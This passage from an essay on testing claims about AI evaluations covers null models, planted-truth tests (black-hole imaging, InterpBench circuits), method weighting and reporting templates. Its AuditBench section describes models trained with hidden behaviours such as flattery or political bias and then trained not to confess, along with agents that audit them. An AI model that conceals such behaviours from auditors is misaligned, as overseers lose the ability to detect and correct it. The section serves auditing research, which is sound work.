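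Banning the word "desperate" therefore doesn't remove the words that usually surround it, such as those about debt or arrest. Because the stories were different, these percentages can't show how far static vectors would reproduce Claude's result.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even on new examples, can't distinguish world models or internal states from word associations, but doesn't conclude that language models lack such models or states. The article vectors have unfair advantages, since each already belongs to the right place or person and they come from Wikipedia, the source of the names. The largest model in the geographical tests was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may do better on held-out continents.

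Both papers on internal states also report that changing activations along these directions changes the models' behaviour. Static vectors have no behaviour, so they can't provide a baseline for this result. A researcher could instead compare it with the effect of changing the activations by the same amount along random directions and along directions for unrelated concepts.

### Finding a stronger rival

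A network with random weights can't do anything useful, so outperforming it is weak evidence. In *Rift*, every lie used to train the linear probe began with a fiction game. If the probe had learned to recognise the game in later layers rather than the lies, it would still easily outperform the same probe on a random network. A better null would keep the fiction game and remove the lies. In general, the most informative null model keeps everything about the real case except the feature in the claim. If the claim is that chat training created a feature, the natural null model is the base model.

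The same applies to behavioural tests, where a null model can be a few lines of code. An evaluator could simulate the indifferent model that picks the first option 70% of the time. If the outcomes always appear in alphabetical order, a Bradley–Terry fit will rank them alphabetically and predict held-out choices with 70% accuracy. An evaluator who ran this simulation first would find the problem before querying the real model.

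Beating even a strong baseline rules out only one explanation. Llama 2 predicts when people died better than averaged word vectors do, but it could do so by identifying them, by associating styles of name with centuries, or by placing people on an internal timeline. Barenholtz recommends testing cases where the words are misleading, such as a place whose name and usual associations suggest the wrong location.

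## Running the method where the answer is known

A null model can expose features that a method invents, but not features that it misses, because it contains nothing to find. A planted-truth test checks for both errors by running the method on systems with built-in answers:

1. Build several systems with different known answers, including some that the analyst doesn't expect.
2. Measure each one as sparsely and noisily as the real system.
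3. Run the complete method without changing it.
4. Count the planted features that the method missed and the features that it invented.

The choice of planted answers determines which failures the test can reveal. In the earlier example, an evaluator tested tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes and estimated the length at which success falls to 10%. If every planted model follows a logistic curve, a logistic fit will recover the right length given enough attempts, and the evaluator will learn little except that the software works. A different planted model might succeed 100%, 90%, 60% and 40% of the time at these lengths, then fall to 20% at 256 minutes and stay there. Its success never falls to 10%, but the logistic curve still gives a length of about 300 minutes and the extended line gives 512. An evaluator who plants only models whose success keeps falling as tasks get longer will never see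 this failure.

### Photographing a black hole with seven telescopes

Astronomers have used planted truths to test an inference from sparse data. In April 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the collaboration turned those observations into the famous image of a bright ring.

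Seven telescopes at five sites took part. Each pair measures one Fourier component of the image at a time:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

Here I is the brightness at each point in the sky, and u and v describe the separation between the two telescopes as seen from the source, in wavelengths. Telescopes further apart measure finer detail. Each pair measures a range of components as the Earth turns, but large gaps remain, and many different images fit the measurements.

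An imaging method therefore has to add assumptions, such as a limited field of view. The collaboration used two types of method. CLEAN builds an image from points of light. Regularised maximum likelihood finds an image that fits the measurements and also scores well on chosen properties, such as smoothness.

Four teams first made images separately, and for seven weeks they were not allowed to discuss their images or even which data looked unreliable. Two teams used regularised maximum likelihood and two mainly used CLEAN. All four got a ring about 40 microarcseconds across (a degree is 3.6 billion microarcseconds), brighter in the south, though its thickness and the brightness around it varied between teams. Working separately stopped the teams from influencing one another, but they all used the same measurements, so the same gaps in the data could have misled all of them.

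### Planted sources with and without a ring

The collaboration then simulated four sources: a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. It chose their sizes so that their signals would resemble M87's in several ways, such as being very weak at similar telescope separations. This makes the test much harder than one with sources whose signals look nothing like M87's. The collaboration also added a large-scale jet and errors at each telescope, and sampled the sources with the real array's coverage.

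Three programs made images of M87 and the planted sources with every combination of a range of settings:

| Program | Combinations tried | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP (CLEAN) | 1,008 | 30 |
| eht-imaging (regularised maximum likelihood) | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI (regularised maximum likelihood) | 10,800 | 529 |

To pass, a combination had to fit the real M87 data acceptably on all four days. Its images of the planted sources also had to be, on average, at least as accurate as the true images blurred to the array's resolution of about 25 microarcseconds. DIFMAP's images tended to fail the first requirement, so the collaboration allowed for an extra 10% error in the data when judging them. For each program, the combination that did best on the planted sources then produced the main images of M87, which showed the ring on all four days.

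Choosing settings this way could tune a method to its test set. The collaboration checked for this by leaving out one source at a time and choosing the settings from the other three. When the disk was left out, all three programs still produced a disk from the disk's data. This is good evidence that the chosen settings don't turn every compact source into a ring.

The programs didn't recover every shape equally well. The errors in eht-imaging's best images were equivalent to blurring the ring by 9.4 microarcseconds and the disk by 18.0, so an average over the planted sources can hide poor recovery of one of them. The second stage also wasn't fully independent of the first, because DIFMAP allows light only inside a chosen window, and the collaboration used the structure in the early images to help place that window.

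### The challenge to the ring

In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) reanalysed the public data and got a different image, with a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away, a fainter feature further west, and light along M87's known jet.

They argue that the ring is an artefact of the gaps in coverage. The array took few measurements at a scale of about 42 microarcseconds, the diameter of the ring, and none between 44 and 46. An uncorrected image of a single point of light would therefore have false bright spots about 45 microarcseconds from the real one and more than 70% as bright. They also report that the ring disappeared when they ran the collaboration's DIFMAP program without its narrow window.

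In their own planted-truth test, Miyoshi and colleagues simulated a single point of light with no noise, calibrated the telescopes on the assumption that the source was a ring, and got a ring. When they assumed two points instead, they got two points. The test shows that a wrong assumption during calibration can carry over into the image when coverage is this sparse. We can infer much less from it about the collaboration's programs, which started from a point or a featureless blob.

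They also object that the collaboration judged settings by how well they reproduced the planted images, and didn't check whether the settings recovered the planted telescope errors. The best settings might then exaggerate the effect of the gaps. But if the settings strongly favoured rings, the disk and the pair of blobs should have come out as rings too. The blobs were 32.3 microarcseconds apart, almost the same distance as the disputed core and knot, and the best settings recovered them with errors equivalent to a blur of 11 to 20 microarcseconds.

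The planted pair lacked the western feature and the detailed jet, so it only partly represents the rival image. A better test would be to plant the whole rival image and run the collaboration's unmodified programs on it. Miyoshi and colleagues' procedure should be tested in the same way on a planted ring.

Goodness of fit doesn't settle the dispute. One check is to add up the signal's phases around a triangle of telescopes, which cancels each telescope's phase errors. In this check, Miyoshi and colleagues calculated a typical mismatch over the first two days of 40.5 degrees for their own image and 38.5 for the ring. Their image matched the signal strengths better, but only after they had calibrated the data to each image, which they acknowledge makes the comparison less independent.

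The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration replied briefly in *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*. It wrote that rings are "unambiguously recovered under a broad range of imaging assumptions, including field of view", and that the data don't constrain the large-scale jet. It cited four independent analyses that found a ring, but didn't discuss the point-source test. Thyagarajan (2021), who worked on one of the four, had started from five shapes, including a point, a disk and an uneven double, and said in a talk that the ring appeared robust but that more data were needed.

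A follow-up to the challenge with the same main title, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), suggests that the independent rings are artefacts of the same kind. More analyses of the 2017 data can't fully settle this because they share its gaps, so new observations are better evidence. *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87* (Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues, 2024) reports images from 2018, when the array had better coverage. *Imaging a ring-like structure and the extended jet of M87* (2024) also reports a ring, at a longer wavelength and joined to the jet, though it doesn't rule out that two bright spots on that ring come from sparse coverage. The ring now seems much more likely to be real than an artefact, but its finer details are less certain.

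### Transformers with a built-in circuit

A researcher looking for a circuit in an ordinary language model has no known correct circuit to compare the result with. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small networks with known circuits. The networks are transformers, as are most language models. For 85 of them, the circuit came from a short program that a tool called Tracr can compile into a transformer. Compiled transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to implement the same circuits.

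The networks were trained with interchange interventions, which insert activations from another input. Interventions on the intended circuit had to change the output as the program predicted, and interventions on other components had to leave it the same. An earlier training method lacked the second requirement, and its networks also used components outside the intended circuit. Researchers who checked their findings against the intended circuits of those networks would have marked some correct findings as false.

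Even with the second requirement, the answer key depends somewhat on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activations with their average, only components in the planted circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero, some components outside the circuit did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

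They compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks, using AUROC to measure how well each method ranked connections in the circuit above the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others: edge attribution patching and two versions of a method that learns which parts of the network to keep. ACDC beat the version that keeps or removes whole components in about 74% of pairings between their scores (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had rated these two about equally good, so it missed a difference that showed up when the circuits were known.

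The averaged-gradient version of edge attribution patching did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is "as good as ACDC" on these tasks, but a real difference could easily go undetected with only 16 networks.

AUROC penalises both missed and false connections, but a method with a high AUROC can still report many false ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 20 of them in the circuit. A method that reports 90% of the true connections and 5% of the others will report 18 true connections and 49 false ones. Its AUROC could be above 0.9 even though nearly three quarters of the connections it reports are false. Researchers who plan to publish a circuit should also count the false connections at the threshold they intend to use.

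The trained networks are more natural than the compiled ones in some respects. In one example, the trained network's weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinary network trained on the same task. But the trained networks' gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every intervention test. The small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on ordinary networks.

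Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such small networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. The small gradients weaken this argument because they could make a method fail here for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. Success is also limited evidence that a method works on language models, since each network performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many.

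### Models with a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in much larger models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

For each behaviour, two models learned from conversations that demonstrated it and two from documents that described it. All four were then trained not to confess when asked. One model of each pair learned only from replies with the confessions removed, while the other also learned from confessions marked as bad examples. Adding the bad examples made models confess less often.

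The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and in most cases had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With 13 tool set-ups and 16 runs per model and set-up, this took 11,648 runs. Here are some of the success rates:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
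|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations in the direction of honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model text to continue, it never did so.

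Missed behaviours lower these success rates, but invented ones don't. A run succeeds if one guess in ten is correct, so a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. False findings are a real problem, because the honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated them. But a guess that doesn't match the planted behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, since Llama may already have had other quirks.

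An auditor could also guess a common behaviour such as flattery without any evidence from the model. Running the agent on the original Llama, as a null model, would show how often its ten guesses match each planted behaviour by luck. Subtracting that rate would better measure what the agent learns from its investigation.

### Whether planted features are easier to find

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the success rate about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. For the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

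Some tools probably work by recovering the training data. Giving the model text to continue succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned about their behaviour from documents of that kind. In another case, the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not leave such concentrated traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

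Planted behaviours can also be unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models against the kinds of questions an auditor might ask, whereas a model that developed a bad habit by accident might readily reveal it when questioned. They argue that researchers should test tools on many kinds of planted models because nobody knows which kinds best resemble future models. This is sensible, but the average success rate still doesn't estimate success on natural behaviours, because it depends on the mix of planted models.

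Tuning is another reason for caution. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours, to choose settings such as how strongly to change activations. One of those 12, a model that opposes AI regulation, is also one of their main examples. Adding a sparse autoencoder's features raised the agent's success on this model from 1 of 16 runs to 8.

Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. On those with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 points. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because six of the 14 models in the first group had been used for tuning and none in the second had. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the group trained on conversations with the weaker training also included six tuning models, and the tools changed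 that group's success rate by only about one point.

Reporting the eight unused behaviours separately would show how much the tuning helped. In a stronger test, other researchers would plant new behaviours by a method that the tool's developers don't know, and would include some models with nothing planted. The developers would finalise the tool and its settings before receiving any of these models, and would have to report "nothing found" for any model in which they found nothing.

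## Handling disagreement between methods and reporting it

Refits, null models and tests with planted truths rule out some methods, but several defensible ones may remain and give different results. An evaluator can then report the range of results, weight the methods by how well they predict, narrow the claim or take more measurements.

The methods disagreed in the four-task example, where success rates were 100%, 90%, 60% and 40% at 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes. Fitting a logistic curve gave a 10% length of about 300 minutes, while extending a straight line gave 512.

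### When a range is enough

A range is a good answer when the existing data don't show which method is right and the decision would be the same at both ends. One curve predicts a 6% success rate on eight-hour tasks and the other predicts 11%. Both rates are too low to let the model do those tasks unsupervised, so someone making that decision doesn't need to know which curve is right.

The range of 300 to 512 minutes covers the estimates from only two curves. It isn't a confidence interval, and a third curve could fall outside it. Evaluators sometimes widen a range by judgement. For one correction to its 80% horizons, METR (2026) suggested an increase of about 20% but found it hard to rule out anything from 0% to 50%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who were predicting benchmark scores, could instead calibrate their range on known scores. They used disagreement between predictors, along with other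 warning signs, to build a 90% prediction interval. An evaluator with no known 10% lengths can't calibrate a range this way.

### Weighting methods by their predictions

Stacking combines methods according to how well they predict held-out results. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it from single-number predictions to whole probability distributions. The evaluator leaves out each result in turn, fits every method to the rest, and records the probability p that each method gives to the missing result. The weights w, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, are those that maximise

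average over results of ln(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

This works well when the data include many cases like the ones the question is about. Yao and colleagues found that the weights were unstable in very small samples.

They prefer stacking to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each method by its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Bayesian averaging suits cases where one of the candidates is true. Otherwise, with enough data, it puts all the weight on the candidate closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better. It is also sensitive to duplicates. In one of their simulations, adding a second copy of a candidate doubled that candidate's weight, whereas in theory duplicates do not change stacking's predictions. An evaluator who uses Bayesian averaging to combine five nearly identical logistic curves and one straight line should therefore not give all six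 equal prior weight.

Neither stacking nor Bayesian averaging can distinguish between rival forms that make the same predictions for all existing data. If p₁ = p₂ for every result, then wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ = p₁ for any weight w, so all weights get the same stacking score. Bayesian averaging returns the prior weights. At 256 minutes, where the logistic curve predicts 11% success and the line predicts 20%, the weighted prediction could be anywhere between the two, depending on the weights.

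When the methods nearly agree, weighting can be more misleading, because small differences inside the measured range determine the forecast outside it. Yao and colleagues describe a simple rule, Akaike weights, which are proportional to

e^(log-likelihood − number of fitted parameters)

On the forty attempts, the two-parameter logistic curve has a log-likelihood of −17.2 and the four-parameter line has −16.7. The weights are 82% and 18%, so the combined prediction at 256 minutes is about 13%. With 10,000 attempts at each length and the same success rates, the line gets nearly all the weight and the prediction becomes 20%, even though the longest task attempted is still 64 minutes.

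Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, warn that a good overall fit doesn't ensure good predictions at a particular input, or for inputs distributed differently from the data. They let the weights vary with the input, so one method can count for more on short tasks and another on long ones. *Bayesian Aggregation* observes that averaging is more likely to help when the candidates do well on different parts of the data. But without results at 256 minutes, the weights at that length are also extrapolated.

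Some forecasts can't sensibly be averaged. Of the four growth curves in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, three reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or 2028 on average, but the fourth almost never reaches it, so the four have no meaningful average date.

### Narrowing the claim

An evaluator can often replace a disputed number with a weaker statement that holds under every method that hasn't been ruled out. In the four-task example, the exact 95% interval for 4 successes in 10 attempts runs from 12% to 74%. Since the lower end is above 10%, the 10% length must be more than 64 minutes for any curve in which success doesn't rise with task length. This limit is stricter than the 39 minutes from a rough approximation for the logistic curve.

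Narrowing a claim makes sense when the weaker statement is still useful. METR does this with Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It also explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work independently.

### How many attempts would settle it

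The evaluator could instead measure the success rate at 256 minutes. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed to reject one prediction, p₀, at the 5% level with 80% probability if the other prediction, p₁, is true:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

To test the line, set p₀ to 0.20 and p₁ to the logistic curve's 0.1133:

1. The square roots are 0.400 and 0.317.
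2. The numerator is 1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.317 = 1.050.
3. Dividing by 0.0867 gives 12.1, and squaring gives about 147.

Testing the logistic prediction instead requires about 122 attempts, so 150 are enough for either test. With 150 attempts, 20 or fewer successes would rule out a 20% success rate, 26 or more would rule out 11%, and 21 to 25 would rule out neither. Ten attempts are far too few, because even ten failures in a row would happen 11% of the time if the true rate were 20%.

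The formula assumes independent attempts. Nguyen and Fithian include a correlation ρ in their model because attempts at the same task tend to agree, even after allowing for the task's difficulty and the AI's ability. With ten attempts per task, the required number of attempts rises by a factor of 1 + 9ρ. If the total correlation were 0.5, the evaluator would need about 800 attempts, ten at each of 80 tasks.

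Even a clear result might not show which form is right. The fitted logistic curve predicts 11% at 256 minutes, but forty attempts don't determine that curve precisely. Another logistic curve predicts 20% there and 95%, 87%, 69% and 43% at the four original lengths, still close to the observed rates. The new attempts would establish the success rate at 256 minutes, which may be all that anyone needs, but ruling out the logistic form would also take many more attempts at the shorter lengths.

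### What the answer is worth

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks of this length. Each attempt costs $15, mostly for checking, and each success saves $100, so using the model pays if it succeeds more than 15% of the time. The company would gain $50,000 if the true rate is 20% and lose about $37,000 if it is 11%. If the company considers the two rates equally likely, using the model is worth $6,600 on average, so without more information it would use the model.

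Knowing the true rate would save the company $37,000 half the time, so perfect information is worth about $18,400, and no test is worth more. If the company were already 90% sure of the line, perfect information would be worth about $3,700.

A test with 150 attempts is worth about $15,400 if the company uses the model only if at least 23 of them succeed. At $15 each, the attempts cost $2,250. If the company had only 1,000 tasks to do, the test would be worth about $1,500, which is less than it costs. The test would also cost more than it's worth if the company had to hire people at $100 an hour to time 150 new tasks, which would cost $64,000.

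Ten attempts would cost $150 and be worth about $3,200 if the company used the model only after two or more successes. Ten attempts can't separate the curves at the usual significance level, but weak evidence can still help someone who has to decide anyway.

### Choosing the next test where the fits disagree

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, describe a way to choose test items one at a time. It builds on an established measure of disagreement. The entropy of a prediction p, in bits, is

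H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the disagreement at a candidate test is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. At 256 minutes, the average prediction is 15.7%, with an entropy of 0.626. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.510 and 0.722, which average 0.616. The disagreement is 0.010 bits per attempt. Here are the results for several lengths, giving the two curves equal weight:

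| Next task | Logistic curve | Straight line | Disagreement, thousandths of a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 68% | 60% | 5 |
| 128 minutes | 21% | 30% | 9 |
| 256 minutes | 11% | 20% | 10 |
| 512 minutes | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| 1,024 minutes | 3% | 0% | 15 |

With the 1,024-minute tasks excluded, 256 minutes is the best choice in the table. The 1,024-minute tasks score highest because a single success there would refute the line's prediction of 0%, but nobody believes the line at that length, so the evaluator would learn very little from refuting it. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* notes that designs are often informative when one theory makes extreme predictions, and recommends simulating the chosen design before running it.

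Choosing tests by disagreement alone can also select ones that don't affect the final estimate. Kossen and colleagues therefore weight the disagreement by the loss, which is how badly the evaluated model would have done on the item. Their procedure fits a set of substitute models that predict the correct answers, scores every untested item, tests the one with the highest score, refits and repeats. They report that this consistently beat earlier methods on image classifiers.

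Psychologists have applied a similar idea to a problem much like the four-task example. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* reproduces a simulation that chooses the delay before a memory test to distinguish a power curve of forgetting from an exponential one. *Knowing what to know* explains that the experimenter starts with prior probabilities for the theories and updates them after each trial, so the choice of tests depends on those priors. Intuition may work less well than this calculation. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a study in which the experiment designed by experts was more expensive and less informative than the one designed by the computer.

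*SecProbe* (2026) tested AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, using the agents' results to create new tasks for levels of ability that the existing tasks measured poorly. Its method reached the precision target with 244 tasks, 26% fewer than the 328 needed when creating tasks at random and 29% fewer than the 346 needed when creating them all at once. However, the target comes from the method's own model of ability, so these figures don't show that the final estimates were closer to the truth. The counts also include only accepted tasks.

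Adaptive tests appear to need fewer tasks partly because they use prior information. In *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a prediction made before a new agent had attempted any tasks was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. Such a prediction is risky for an agent unlike its predecessors.

Tests that measure ability efficiently may also be poor for choosing between curves. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a task's information about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at a 50% success rate and half as high at about 15% or 85%. An evaluator who picked the most informative tasks would keep choosing ones of around half an hour, where the two curves nearly agree.

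### How adaptive choice biases averages

Suppose half of a large benchmark is easy and half is hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones right. Its true score is 55%. If an adaptive method chooses hard items 80% of the time, the plain average of the results will be about 34%.

The evaluator can correct this by weighting the items, as in importance sampling. The method chose hard items 1.6 times as often as random sampling would, so each hard item gets a weight of 1/1.6 = 0.625. It chose easy items 0.4 times as often, so each easy item gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The corrected average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 90% = 55%.

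Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use an exact version for sampling without replacement. For the m-th of M tests from a pool of N, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1)

where Q is the probability with which the method chose that item. The correction needs every remaining item to have some chance of selection, so they mix in a little random sampling. It can't rescue a method that always picks the highest-scoring item, as the one in *Active Surrogate Estimators* does. That method estimates the average from its substitute models instead, and errors in those models go straight into the result.

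An evaluator who wants both a good curve and a fair average can choose the task lengths adaptively and draw tasks at random within each length. The success rate at each length is still a fair estimate, but the evaluator has to weight the lengths to get an overall score. Keeping a small random sample separate from the adaptive tests is even simpler.

### A report for the four-task example

The rows below are a template for reporting a result when methods disagree. The entries cover the original forty attempts, before any tests at 256 minutes.

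| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The task lengths at which this model, under fixed settings, succeeds on 80%, 50% and 10% of attempts at tasks from a stated population |
| Measurements | Ten attempts at each of four lengths (1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes), with 10, 9, 6 and 4 successes |
| Methods tried | Logistic curve fitted by maximum likelihood; straight lines between neighbouring points, with the last one extended |
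| Range of results | 80%: 6.3 to 8.7 minutes. 50%: 32 to 34 minutes, with a sampling interval of about 14 to 84 for the logistic curve. 10%: about 300 to 512 minutes, before sampling error |
| Tests passed | The 50% length hardly changes with the method |
| Tests failed | Without the 64-minute results, the logistic curve predicts 15% success at 64 minutes and the line predicts 30%; the observed rate was 40%. On a planted model whose success levels off at 20%, both methods return a 10% length that doesn't exist |
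| Claims withdrawn | Any single figure for the 10% length, and the claim that the model has one |
| Claims kept | The 50% length is probably between 14 and 84 minutes. If success never rises with length, any 10% length is above 64 minutes |

The failed prediction at 64 minutes is weak evidence because it rests on ten attempts, but both methods predicted too low a success rate. An evaluator who extends the measurements to 256 minutes should therefore be prepared for a success rate above 20%, in which case neither curve would be right.

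The withdrawn claims belong in the report because readers may have seen them in a draft, a talk or a chart. Including them also lets readers see what the tests changed.

### When the full report is owed

One objection to these reporting requirements is that they would stifle exploratory work. A researcher who looks at a hundred directions in a model's activations in an afternoon can't produce a table for each, and most of them won't yield a finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers need to provide the full report only when they present a finding as established.

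The paper also argues that the checks needn't take many resources. Researchers can resample activations they have already saved, and several null models take a single run of the network or less. This is less reassuring for behavioural tests, where new measurements can take far more resources than the analysis. According to the paper, researchers don't have to write out the formal notation every time, but they should be able to say what they chose if asked.

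The exemption is easy to abuse, since a suggestive chart can come to be treated as an established finding just because people repeat it. A researcher can prevent some of this with a short note next to the chart, such as "one prompt, one fitting method, no null model". Anyone who later relies on the finding should run the missing checks.

### Questions for judging someone else's result

These questions start with the cheapest to answer, and a reader can stop as soon as one of them undermines the claim.

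1. What exact quantity is the claim about, and does it lie within the measured range? The abstract and one chart usually show this. A claim that the model's 10% length is 300 minutes already needs extra support, because the longest task took 64.
2. How many separate things did the researchers measure? Forty attempts at four tasks provide much less evidence about tasks in general than forty attempts at forty tasks.
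3. Does the reported interval allow for other methods, or only for another sample? The methods section should show whether every refit used the same curve.
4. What simple alternative did the result have to beat? Random guessing is a weak rival for a linear probe if word vectors or a randomised network could do nearly as well.
5. Did the researchers choose the tests, settings or examples after seeing results? If so, look for results on data that played no part in the choice.
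6. Does the conclusion survive a different fit, or the removal of one group of items? With published data, a reader can often check this in an afternoon.
7. Does the method give the right answer on simulated data, both with and without the claimed feature? This takes working code and perhaps a day or two.
8. Which new measurement would the rival explanations predict differently? Swapping the order of two options may take minutes, while timing people on four-hour tasks may take weeks, so it is worth estimating the value of the answer first.
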